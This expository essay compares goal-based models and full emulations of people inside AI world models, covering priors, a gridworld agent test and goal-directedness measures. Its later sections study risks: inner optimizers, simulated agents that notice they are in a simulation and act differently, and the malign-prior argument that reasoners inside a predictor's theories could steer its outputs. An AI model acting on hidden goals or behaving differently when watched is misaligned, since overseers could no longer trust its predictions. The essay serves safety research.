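# Goal-Based Models and Detailed Simulations of Agents inside AI World Models

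## Two ways to represent an agent in a world model

A world model is a system's representation of how the world works, which the system uses to predict what it has not observed. An AI system that learns from text, video or records of daily life needs a world model that covers people, who act on goals and beliefs. The model can represent such agents in two main ways. A goal-based model describes a person compactly, by her goal, her beliefs and how reliably she acts on them. An emulation predicts her choice by reproducing the steps of her thinking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. The difference between the two kinds of representation matters for such designs because their theories would have to cover people too.

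A nurse is standing at a tram stop at 8:35. Her shift starts at nine, and the board shows that her tram is cancelled. She can wait for the following tram, walk, take a taxi or phone the ward. A goal-based model can predict her choice in a few lines. She wants to be on the ward by nine without spending money, the walk takes twenty minutes, and the following tram would get her there at ten past, so she walks. An emulation simulates her thoughts step by step. She reads the board, remembers that a "cancelled" tram turned up anyway last Thursday, feels yesterday's blister, decides to give it two minutes, and is still standing there at a quarter to nine, so the emulation predicts that she waits. If she does wait, the goal-based model can represent that only as an error. On most mornings the two predictions agree, but the emulation takes far more computing.

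### Stances and levels

People routinely predict what others will do from what they want, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory on this habit, which he called the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure. The predictor treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which starts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, and with the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what it was built to do. The design stance lets almost anyone tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

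His example is a telephone call. An onlooker hears only Mrs Gardner's side of it and gathers that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner, and should buy wine on the way. The onlooker predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle in a paper bag. A Martian with perfect knowledge of physics makes the same prediction, but has to track an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that averts a collision at a junction five miles away. An emulation of Mrs Gardner's husband would fall between these two methods, because it would track his thoughts but not his molecules.

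One worry about the method is that it seems to find goals everywhere. Dennett's own test case was the lectern in front of him, which one could describe as a rational agent that wants above all to stay where it is. He dismissed the description because it adds no predictive power. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same worry about AI systems: people who probe for intentional behaviour will find it, so a measure of goal-directedness depends on the standpoint they choose. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that the stance is optional and that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. This is less of a problem for a learner whose only task is prediction, because it need not settle whether the nurse really has the goal. It only has to compare that description with its rivals, and for the lectern, the plain statement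 that lecterns stay put is better because it is simpler and predicts just as well.

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction for machines and brains that process information. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), uses a cash register to explain three levels at which one has to understand such a system. At the level of computational theory, the register does addition, because the rules of fair pricing (such as buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. At the level of representation and algorithm, it may use Arabic numerals and carry digits from right to left. At the level of hardware, it consists of wheels or transistors, but a child can carry out the same algorithm with a pencil.

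A goal-based model of the nurse stays at the computational level. Much of its brevity comes from not specifying which algorithm her brain runs. Her goal is enough to predict what she does when she reasons well, but her particular mistakes depend on how she reasons. An emulation can help predict those mistakes because it specifies an algorithm, and Marr noted that algorithms for the same task fail in very different ways when a problem strains them or information runs short.

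Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, put both kinds of model on one scale by measuring patterns in bits. Sending a picture of 900 black or white dots, dot by dot, takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular black and white bars with a few stray dots, the sender can use fewer bits by sending the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. He then imagined two gamblers betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for an error rate of perhaps 5%. Brown forecasts better, but each forecast takes him more work, so Jones can place more bets and may end up just as rich. Dennett thought the choice between the two patterns depended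 on how quickly one has to decide, how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

### Weighing theories by fit, brevity and computing time

A learner with explicit starting weights can settle the dispute between Jones and Brown by arithmetic. A theory, or hypothesis, is one candidate explanation of the data inside a world model. Its posterior is the weight it has after the data, which is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave the data:

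$$w(T \mid D) = \frac{w(T)\,P(D \mid T)}{\sum_{T'} w(T')\,P(D \mid T')}$$

Here *T* is the theory, *D* the data and *w(T)* the prior weight. The sum runs over all theories under consideration, so the posterior weights add up to one.

A simplicity prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory that is *ℓ(T)* bits long starts with

$$w(T) = 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

The halving comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's way of assigning probabilities to strings of data. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a string's probability as the chance that a universal computer prints it when fair coin flips supply the program. Each extra bit of program requires one more flip to come out right, which halves the chance of getting that program. Running time does not affect this probability, so a program that takes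 a century counts the same as one of the same length that finishes at once.

A speed prior also penalises theories that take long to compute. Filan and colleagues divide the weight by the number of computing steps *t* that the program needs to produce the data:

$$w(T) = \frac{2^{-\ell(T)}}{t(T)} = 2^{-(\ell(T) + \log_2 t(T))}$$

Doubling the running time therefore adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in 2002. His version squares the length term and then divides by the time, up to a constant factor. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains the time penalty with a monkey at a keyboard, which has to type a limit on the running time before it types the program. A limit of 2^50 steps is a number about fifty binary digits long, which gives a fair intuition for why the penalty follows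 the logarithm of the time.

In theory, penalising computation time reduces a predictor's accuracy only slightly. Filan and colleagues prove this for data whose true probabilities can be estimated efficiently to within a constant factor. After *n* predictions, their predictor's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities by at most the order of √(*n* log *n*). Their bounds are only a logarithmic factor worse than those for Solomonoff's predictor. Neither predictor can be run in practice, because Solomonoff's prior is incomputable and theirs takes doubly exponential time to compute. They serve as idealised learners whose preferences researchers can work out on paper.

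Taking logarithms turns the comparison into a sum. A theory's total is its length plus, for each observation, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. An event given probability one adds nothing, and an event given a chance of one in eight adds three bits. A speed prior also adds the logarithm of the theory's running time. The theory with the lowest total has the highest posterior. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) apply this method to the intentional stance in *Agents and Devices* and stress that the starting bias fades as evidence accumulates. If a learner mixes all its theories by weight, its total over the observations is never higher than the best theory's total over the observations plus that theory's length.

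### The standard goal-based model

A goal-based model can enter this comparison only if it gives probabilities. It needs a planner, meaning a procedure that turns a goal into behaviour, and some allowance for error. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

*Q(s,a)* is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and chooses optimally from then on, and β is her degree of rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that she picks at random when β = 0 and always takes the best option in the limit as β goes to infinity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, assume this choice rule, perfect optimality or one close relative.

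For the nurse, suppose that walking is worth one unit more than each of the other three options, which are equally good. With β at about 3.3, the exponential is 27 for walking and 1 for each of the others. She therefore walks with probability 27/30, or 90%, and takes each alternative with probability 3.3%.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a better justification for the rule than convenience. It assumes that a person settles for results that fall short of the best by some average amount. The Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy of all the probability distributions that match this shortfall, so it adds no further assumptions about her choices. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

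The Boltzmann rule remains a limited account of human error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to rival models of noisy choice, such as the random-utility models of marketing research, in which a person maximises utilities that fluctuate at random. It argues that inferring people's values accurately takes richer models of bounded rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses the Boltzmann rule but cautions that it models only a failure to maximise the true reward, not learning or exploration. Some errors can be modelled with small changes. In *Human irrationality*, changing how heavily future rewards count produces a short-sighted person, and changing her beliefs about the effects of her actions produces an over-optimistic one. Each change adds perhaps a number or two to the description, so a goal-based model can include many human quirks and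 stay short.

### When the emulation overtakes the goal-based model

In a constructed example, a learner watches a person and records which of four possible actions they take each time. The goal-based model takes 306 bits to state, including the planner, goal, beliefs and error rate. It gives 90% probability to the action it predicts and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Encoding an action takes 0.15 bits when the prediction is right and 4.9 bits when it is wrong, so the average is about 0.63 bits per action if the model is right 90% of the time. The emulation takes 5,000 bits to state and 0.40 bits per action, the same average as a model that is right a little over 94% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other actions.

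The emulation starts 4,694 bits behind and gains about 0.23 bits with every action. It draws level after about 20,600 actions:

$$n = \frac{5000 - 306}{0.6275 - 0.40} \approx 20{,}600$$

If the learner records one action per waking minute, that is about three weeks of a person's life. Before this point the goal-based model has nearly all the posterior weight, and after it the emulation does. The odds shift from a thousand to one against the emulation to a thousand to one in its favour in fewer than 90 actions.

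Computing time makes little difference under a speed prior. If the emulation needs 2^50 steps per action and the goal-based model needs 2^20, then at a trillion steps a second they take 19 minutes and a microsecond per action. Both running times grow in proportion to the number of actions, so their ratio stays at 2^30. The total penalty on the emulation is therefore 30 bits, which delays the crossing by about 130 actions. Schmidhuber's version of the prior leads to much the same conclusion. It doubles the weight of program length, but the programs it compares print the data outright, so they include corrections for their own prediction errors. The doubling applies to those corrections too, which shortens the delay to about 66 actions.

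A penalty proportional to time itself would affect the emulation differently. Filan and colleagues don't analyse such a prior, but a developer who pays for computing by the step faces something like it. If every step adds a fixed fraction of a bit to the penalty, the emulation uses 2^50 steps each time to save 0.23 bits, so it never catches up unless it can run about 5 × 10^15 steps or more for each bit of penalty. How well emulation does therefore depends heavily on the form of the time penalty, which the mathematics of prediction does not determine. Even without any penalty, the machine that runs a trillion steps a second would need about nine months of computing to follow this one person to the point where the emulation catches up.

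If the goal-based model were right only 70% of the time, it would need about 1.36 bits per action, and the emulation would overtake it after some 4,900 actions. But 5,000 bits is very little for describing a human mind. If the emulation instead took five billion bits, it would need about 22 billion actions to catch up. A learner with data on many people could reach that total, since 22 billion actions is fewer than three for each person alive, and it would need to state a general account of how human brains work only once. The outcome would then depend on how many further bits each individual needs. A general-purpose planner for goal-based models also needs stating only once, so pooled data do not automatically favour the emulation.

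### Detail and length

A theory's length and its detail are separate quantities, even though the emulation in the example is both longer to write down and slower to run. Length is the number of bits needed to state the theory. Detail, in the sense that matters for emulation, is how much of the inner workings of the person (or the world) the theory computes while making a prediction.

| | Short to state | Long to state |
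|---|---|---|
| Little computed | "She takes the 8:40 tram" | A Go-playing network's weights |
| Much computed | One law of physics, run step by step | A record of one particular brain, run step by step |

Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that can play at a high level without any look-ahead. A mechanical description of the network consists mostly of a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, but it takes only one short sentence to say that the network wants to win at Go. Turning that goal into an actual move takes a planner, however, and a planner that examined every continuation would need far more computing than the network does. The goal-based theory is therefore shorter but possibly slower in this case.

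Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer in the Game of Life belongs in the lower left of the table. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. This law is the system's whole physics, and it fits in two or three sentences. Enthusiasts have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, and Dennett imagined one that plays chess. Predicting its move from the law means calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. A person who takes the intentional stance instead predicts the move by working out the best one for White. She needs the rules of chess and a key for reading cells as pieces, which may well take more words to state than the law, but she can do the computation in her head.

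A simplicity prior penalises only description length (the columns of the table), so it may favour a theory that has a short description but simulates everyone in full when run. A speed prior also penalises runtime (the rows), adding one bit for each doubling. A "compact" model of a person could be one with a short description or one that takes little computation to run. The distinction matters because arguments for the safety of compact models sometimes rely on the first property and sometimes on the second.

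### What "safer" can mean

Compact models of agents seem safer because a goal and a number β look too simple to do anything. "Safer" can mean three different things, and a model can be safer in one sense but not in another.

A modelled agent's aims should not steer the world model's output. For example, a prediction about a fraudster should describe what he would do without becoming an act of fraud. Bengio and colleagues argue that a modeller need not be an agent to model agents scientifically, including humans. This is convincing when the fraudster's goal is one quantity in an equation and the output is the probability that he strikes this week. It is less convincing when the question is what he would write to his next victim, because a competent planner finds wording that works, and anyone who reads the prediction reads that wording. Describing the fraudster's goal briefly does not prevent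 this. The planner's capability and who sees its results matter much more. A trained network may also contain an inner optimizer, a process that searches for options that score well on some objective, and that objective need not belong to any person in the data.

"Safer" can also mean that the modelled agent cannot recognise and exploit its situation. Situational awareness is an agent's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing or simulating it. The Boltzmann model of the nurse contains only a timetable, a walking time and a clock, so it cannot represent the possibility that the tram stop is a simulation. An emulation that reproduces her reasoning might consider that possibility if its surroundings looked wrong to her, and her next action would then no longer be a guide to what the real nurse does. A goal-based model can have the same problem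 if its beliefs include the possibility that a predictor is running it and its planner is good enough to compute the action that suits that possibility. Leaving such beliefs out prevents this, but they are harder to leave out of a model of someone who works on AI than a model of a nurse at a tram stop.

The two kinds of model also differ in whether running them could create a mind that someone could harm. A goal-based model of a nurse includes her blister only as a small penalty on walking. A detailed simulation of her brain goes through whatever steps her brain goes through when the blister hurts. If reproducing those steps is enough for experience, then something feels the blister. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether it is enough.

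An emulation of a newborn in pain could be unsafe because it might suffer, even though a newborn has no schemes and no suspicions about its surroundings. The fraudster's planner could be unsafe because of steering, even if it contains nobody who can suffer. Whether a theory contains someone who could suffer or notice the simulation depends on what the theory computes. A simplicity prior depends only on the theory's length, so a high weight under that prior is no evidence that the theory is safe in either respect.

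## A gridworld test of whether a system is better described by a goal or by a rule

A plain rule can be an alternative to a goal-based model, and it is simpler than an emulation. For example, "if the board shows a cancellation, walk" also predicts what the nurse does, without a goal or a planner. Orseau and colleagues built a test that uses only a system's behaviour to judge whether a rule or a goal describes it better. They call the system a device if an input-output rule describes it better, and an agent if a goal does. A falling stone is clearly a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple.

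### Two mixtures and one posterior

At the start the observer does not know which rule or which goal might fit, so the test averages over many of each. Let *x* be the sequence of inputs the system receives and *y* the sequence of its outputs. The device mixture and the agent mixture give the outputs these probabilities:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d\, P(y \mid x, d) \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u\, P(y \mid x, u)$$

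Here *d* ranges over rules, *u* over goals, and the weights in each sum add up to one. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior weight of one half and assume that one of the two produced the behaviour. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior for "agent":

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{\tfrac12 M_g}{\tfrac12 M_d + \tfrac12 M_g} = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-(L_d - L_g)}}$$

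*L* is the number of bits needed to encode the outputs under each mixture, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of *M*. The prior probabilities of one half cancel, so the posterior depends only on the difference in *L*. The posterior for "agent" passes 99.9% once the outputs take ten fewer bits to encode with goals than with rules.

The test world is a walled grid with four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) at fixed places. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. The experimenters choose its moves, so the triangle has no real goal for the test to detect.

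A rule specifies the triangle's move in each of 24 contexts, defined by the kind of cell ahead (wall, empty or one of four balloons) and the last move. There are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device mixture learns as it goes, giving each move in a context the probability (times that move has occurred there + 1) / (visits to that context + 4).

The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, a planner works out from the map which moves lead to the balloon soonest. The modelled agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise errs, and the mixture averages over all values of ε between 0 and 1. If every step has exactly one best move and the triangle makes it on *k* of *T* steps, a goal gives the whole sequence the probability

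$$P(y \mid x, u) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}} \left(\frac13\right)^{T-k}$$

The factor of one third appears because the three wrong moves split the error probability equally. When two moves are equally good, each gets half the probability, which adds one bit for that step.

### The six trajectories

The table gives five of the results, converted from natural logarithms to bits. Assigning equal probability to each of the four moves would give a loss of two bits per step.

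| Trajectory | Cost under rules | Cost under goals | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 26.1 | 54.1 | Rule, 270 million to one |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Goal, 940 to one |
| To the blue balloon by a poor route, 66 steps | 120.5 | 103.9 | Goal, 98,000 to one |
| Leaving one balloon for another midway | 93.0 | 43.7 | Goal, 700 trillion to one |
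| Random moves, 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Rule, 12 to one |

In the remaining run, the triangle went straight until it met a wall and then turned, and the rule again fitted better. Seeing how short the rule is weakens any impression that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

The trip to the blue balloon took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The goal still fitted better because the balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there is unlikely under the rules. On the random run, both mixtures needed more than the 200 bits that guessing takes. The 92% posterior for "device" means only that the rule mixture needed fewer bits than the goal mixture. The test assumes that one of its two mixtures is right, so it cannot reject both.

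To account for the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues let the modelled agent switch goals, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. Without switching, the goal-based description would have taken 132.9 bits, 40 more than the rule-based one.

### Repetition and variety

In the circling run, each lap passes through four contexts, each with its own move. The mixture gives the move probability 1/4 on the first visit to a context, 2/5 on the second, then 1/2, 4/7 and so on. Over 25 steps the triangle meets three contexts six times each, with a product of 1/84 per context, and the fourth seven times, with a product of 1/120. The whole run therefore has a probability of about one in 71 million, or 26.1 bits. After twelve steps the rules are already ahead of guessing by a hundred to one. No balloon explains the laps, so the goals give the run a slightly lower probability than guessing does.

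On a purposeful trip, the best move in a given context often differs from place to place. Suppose that twelve times the triangle has just moved right and has an empty cell ahead. If it continues right every time, the rules need 8.8 bits to encode those moves. If it turns upward on four of the twelve, they need 17.8 bits. The planner predicts the turns from the corners in the map. As long as every move is the best one, the number of bits needed under the correct goal grows only with the logarithm of the trip's length, plus one bit wherever two moves are equally good. So a goal does best against the rules when behaviour is efficient but varied, and the difference is much smaller when efficient behaviour always looks the same.

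### What the verdict depends on

The goals succeed partly because the planner has more information. It has the whole map, including the balloons, while a rule's input extends only one cell ahead. A rule that also received the direction of the magenta balloon might do nearly as well on the straight trip. This experiment cannot separate the benefit of assuming a goal from the benefit of having the map.

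The result also depends on the number of goals. Suppose the triangle moves right twenty times past empty cells, and exactly one goal fits. The rules assign this a probability of 1/1,771. With four equally weighted goals, the agent mixture assigns it 1/84, about 21 times as much. With a hundred, it assigns 1/2,100, slightly less than the rules do. The choice of goals can also reverse the result. If the list included "keep visiting these four cells in turn", the circling triangle would be a very efficient agent.

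Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise the worry in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that to call something an agent, an observer must choose a boundary around it, the causal variables, a principle for what counts as a meaningful goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting. For example, one can say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and only a further principle makes that goal seem empty. Their argument is philosophical and includes no formal proof, and they allow that predictive power could serve as a principle for choosing among frames. Orseau and colleagues adopt essentially that principle, but still have to choose a language for describing rules and goals.

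A universal language does not remove the choice. Suppose the rules include every computable program, weighted by a simplicity prior that ignores running time. One of these programs contains a planner, so any goal-based description can be turned into a rule by adding its goal to that program. This lengthens the description by at most the length of the planner, which limits the goals' lead over rules however long the observation lasts. Rules can also be turned into goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. For example, the system can be assigned the belief that any deviation from what it actually does would make success impossible. This description amounts to the rule plus a short wrapper, so the rules' lead over goals is limited too. Once both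 classes are this broad, more data on deterministic behaviour can move the odds only within fixed limits set by the language.

McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a no-go theorem and a challenge for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. It shows that one cannot recognise agents by finding behaviour that only goals can explain. It is less of a problem for a learner that weighs descriptions by length, because the wrapped rule is longer than the rule itself. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such contrived beliefs will rarely be useful, but their framework does not yet rank one attribution above another.

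### Planning time and fallible agents

The gridworld comparison also leaves out the planner's running time. Orseau and colleagues warn that penalizing rules for their running time but not agents for their planning time may make everything look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate. This correction is crude because a goal that takes ten bits to state gets the same extra penalty in a small room as in a vast maze.

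Applying a speed prior to both the goal and the rule can change the result. Suppose the planner needs 64,000 computation steps to solve the grid and a rule needs one per move. If the straight trip to the magenta balloon took twenty moves, the planner would run 3,200 times as long as the rule, and the goal's 940-to-one lead would become a lead of about three to one for the rule. On the 66-move trip to the blue balloon, the goal would still lead by about a hundred to one.

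The result depends as much on what counts as an agent as on how planning is counted. The general framework allows agents with imperfect models of their surroundings, but in the gridworld every modelled agent plans on the true map, so a triangle that wrongly believed a corridor was blocked would seem to make a series of errors. With an error rate of 20%, each wrong move adds 3.6 bits more to the description than a right one, so including a false belief that takes six bits to state shortens the description after two such moves. Similarly, allowing goal switches adds at most about six bits over a 66-step run without a switch, and it saved 89 bits on the run with one.

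McGregor and colleagues use the puzzle of the absent-minded driver to show that the best behaviour for an agent with limited memory can be random. The driver must leave the motorway at the second of two identical-looking exits, but he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. His best plan is to turn off with some probability at each exit. A test whose agents all have perfect memory would count his randomness as error.

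### Later measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the competing rules with a single baseline, a system that picks at random. Their maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the number of bits by which the best-fitting Boltzmann model improves on that baseline:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log_2 P_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

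Here π is the system's actual behaviour, *U* the goal, β the degree of rationality and *n* the number of options at each step. The paper uses natural logarithms, but the scores below are in bits. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs to one side. The mouse scores one bit per choice if it always goes to the cheese, and 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores one bit, since β can be negative.

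The test used a grid of four by ten squares with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score fell towards zero as the agent's behaviour became more random. It also fell when the target area was widened, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When the algorithm could choose the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and a narrower goal explained this behaviour better.

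MEG would not distinguish the wall-following triangle from a planner that likes walls, because it does not compare the goal with a rule as descriptions of the behaviour. The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The calculation may become intractable in large environments.

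*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also considers two mice after the same cheese. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what each expects of the other. The computation needed to solve such games exactly grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This problem arises constantly in a world model that covers people, whereas the gridworld has only one moving thing in it.

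*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also uses a Bayesian comparison, but with different hypotheses. It compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. With equal priors, the ratio of these probabilities is the posterior odds, as in the gridworld test. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in 10,000 small artificial environments. The best single clue was how often a policy stayed in place, which reward-seeking policies did less.

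They then fine-tuned copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, some on a sparse signal (the loss on one random token per text) and others on the loss on all tokens. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that the type of training signal has a detectable effect on the activations. Interpreting that effect as goal-directedness requires the further assumption that sparse signals make systems pursue goals.

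A low score on any of these measures may reflect lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system with what it could have done:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

In one study, language models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only with noise. A separate task tested how well each model could measure. If random building gives 15 cm and full use of a model's skill would give 18 cm, a model that builds 17 cm scores two thirds. Most models from early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task. A Boltzmann model would use a single parameter, β, for both failure to use a skill and lack of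 the skill, although the two lead to different predictions when the task changes.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in the triangle's role in a grid. Its moves became less efficient in larger and more cluttered grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of something heading for a target. When there was no door to open, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards it. Describing the model as trying to reach the exit, with random errors, does not predict this pattern, but adding a small detail about keys would. They also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and found that its moves broadly agreed with this map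 even where the map was imprecise.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) had already proposed checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with beliefs and goals, rather than comparing predictions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise argues that behaviour is not enough to detect agency, because circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could.

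The disagreement extends to purely reactive systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a rating scheme that puts purely reactive behaviour at its lowest level of purpose, but Orseau and colleagues would readily call AlphaGo's purely reactive network an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a precise, measurable definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem.

### Where an emulation would fit

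Neither mixture in the gridworld contains an emulation. The rules are tables that react to one cell and one previous move, and the goals come with a planner that does not try to copy the process that produces the triangle's moves. If the device mixture included all programs, it would contain emulations as well as simple rules like "turn when you meet a wall". A high posterior for "device" would then not show which kind of program accounted for it. Comparing goals with emulations requires putting emulations in a separate class and penalizing their length, as in the example where the emulation needed about three weeks of data to catch up.

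The gridworld also records too little to show what an emulation is good at. McGregor and colleagues point out that a person can believe there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of that number is 49. Their framework can't attribute one belief without the other, because both pick out the same state of the world. They suspect that explaining people's delays and errors requires an account of how people process information. An emulation could predict how long someone takes to get from seven to 49, but a list of moves in a grid doesn't include that time.

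## The universal prior, where the shortest theory may simulate its agents in full

A learner that compares goals with emulations needs a starting weight for every theory of either kind. Solomonoff's universal prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit as described earlier, provides one for every computer program. It gives a string of data *x* the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

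The sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. These include planners with their goals, the gridworld rules, step-by-step simulations of brains, and countless programs that nobody would write. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) argues that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian method with this sum, since the usual guidelines for choosing theories and weights can fail in complex situations.

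Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the universal prior's weights are incomputable and depend on the choice of universal machine (in effect, a programming language). Priors for different languages converge as data accumulate, but before that they can differ by more than the few dozen bits on which some of the arguments below depend.

### How a short theory can contain everyone

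In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) invents a language that works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters, but putting the ordinary Python program in quotation marks and using a command that runs quoted text takes 66. The longer the program, the more this method saves. Similarly, the shortest program that produces some data may do so indirectly, through a much larger computation.

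Suppose the data are what a person types. A program could predict her typing by simulating her and her room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Mark Xu thinks the universe may take fewer bits to describe than the Earth, because its starting conditions were simpler. A program that simulated the universe would compute everyone who ever lived, and the universal prior would not penalize it for that computation.

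*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) quotes a bit count by Wei Dai that splits the length of such a theory into three parts: the laws of physics, the starting conditions and a pointer to the observer. The pointer can be short. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so singling out one cubic metre during one second takes about 326 bits, or 41 characters of text. It is harder to specify a rule that turns the matter at that spot into the record the learner sees.

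Suppose the laws and starting conditions take 8,000 bits, the location 326 and the reading rule 20,000. Suppose also that the theory needs 0.40 bits per action, like the emulation in the earlier example, because chance still affects what people do. The goal-based model from that example takes 306 bits plus 0.63 bits per action. The theory's total becomes shorter than the goal-based model's after about 123,000 actions, or four months of one person's waking time at one action per minute.

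The physical theory does better when the data cover more people. Once its reading rule can recognise a person, it needs 33 bits to pick out any one of eight billion people. If a goal-based theory needs 200 bits for each person's goals, beliefs and habits, the physical theory becomes shorter at about 170 people, even before counting prediction errors. If the reading rule took five million bits, the physical theory would become shorter at about 30,000 people.

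A theory stated in goals and institutions is therefore shorter when the data cover few people for a short time, or give only totals, such as a tram line's passengers per year. It is also shorter if the reading rule is very long. Nobody knows how long that rule would be, but Mark Xu expects picking out the typing to be very complicated. If accidents of history decided which languages and cities arose, the physical theory needs extra bits for each accident that shows up in the data, and so does the goal-based theory, because it has to state the language and the street plan outright.

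### Could the inhabitants steer the predictions?

In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that reasoners inside such theories would gain control over some of the predictions. Mark Xu's post restates the argument, which applies when people rely on the prior for an important decision. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which a human will think in a sealed room for a year, and people ask the predictor now what the human will write.

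The argument assumes that a very short program can run a universe in which reasoners evolve. Using the Game of Life as a guide, Mark Xu estimates about 4 bytes for the rules in a favourable language, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at intervals. He rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are a guess, since nobody has shown that a pattern of that size produces life. Wyeth adds that life has to evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may take too many bits. Mark Xu counters that some large numbers are short to state. Both points are correct, since "step 10^120" takes a few characters while an arbitrary step of that size takes about 400 bits. The inhabitants would therefore have to act at one of the easily stated times.

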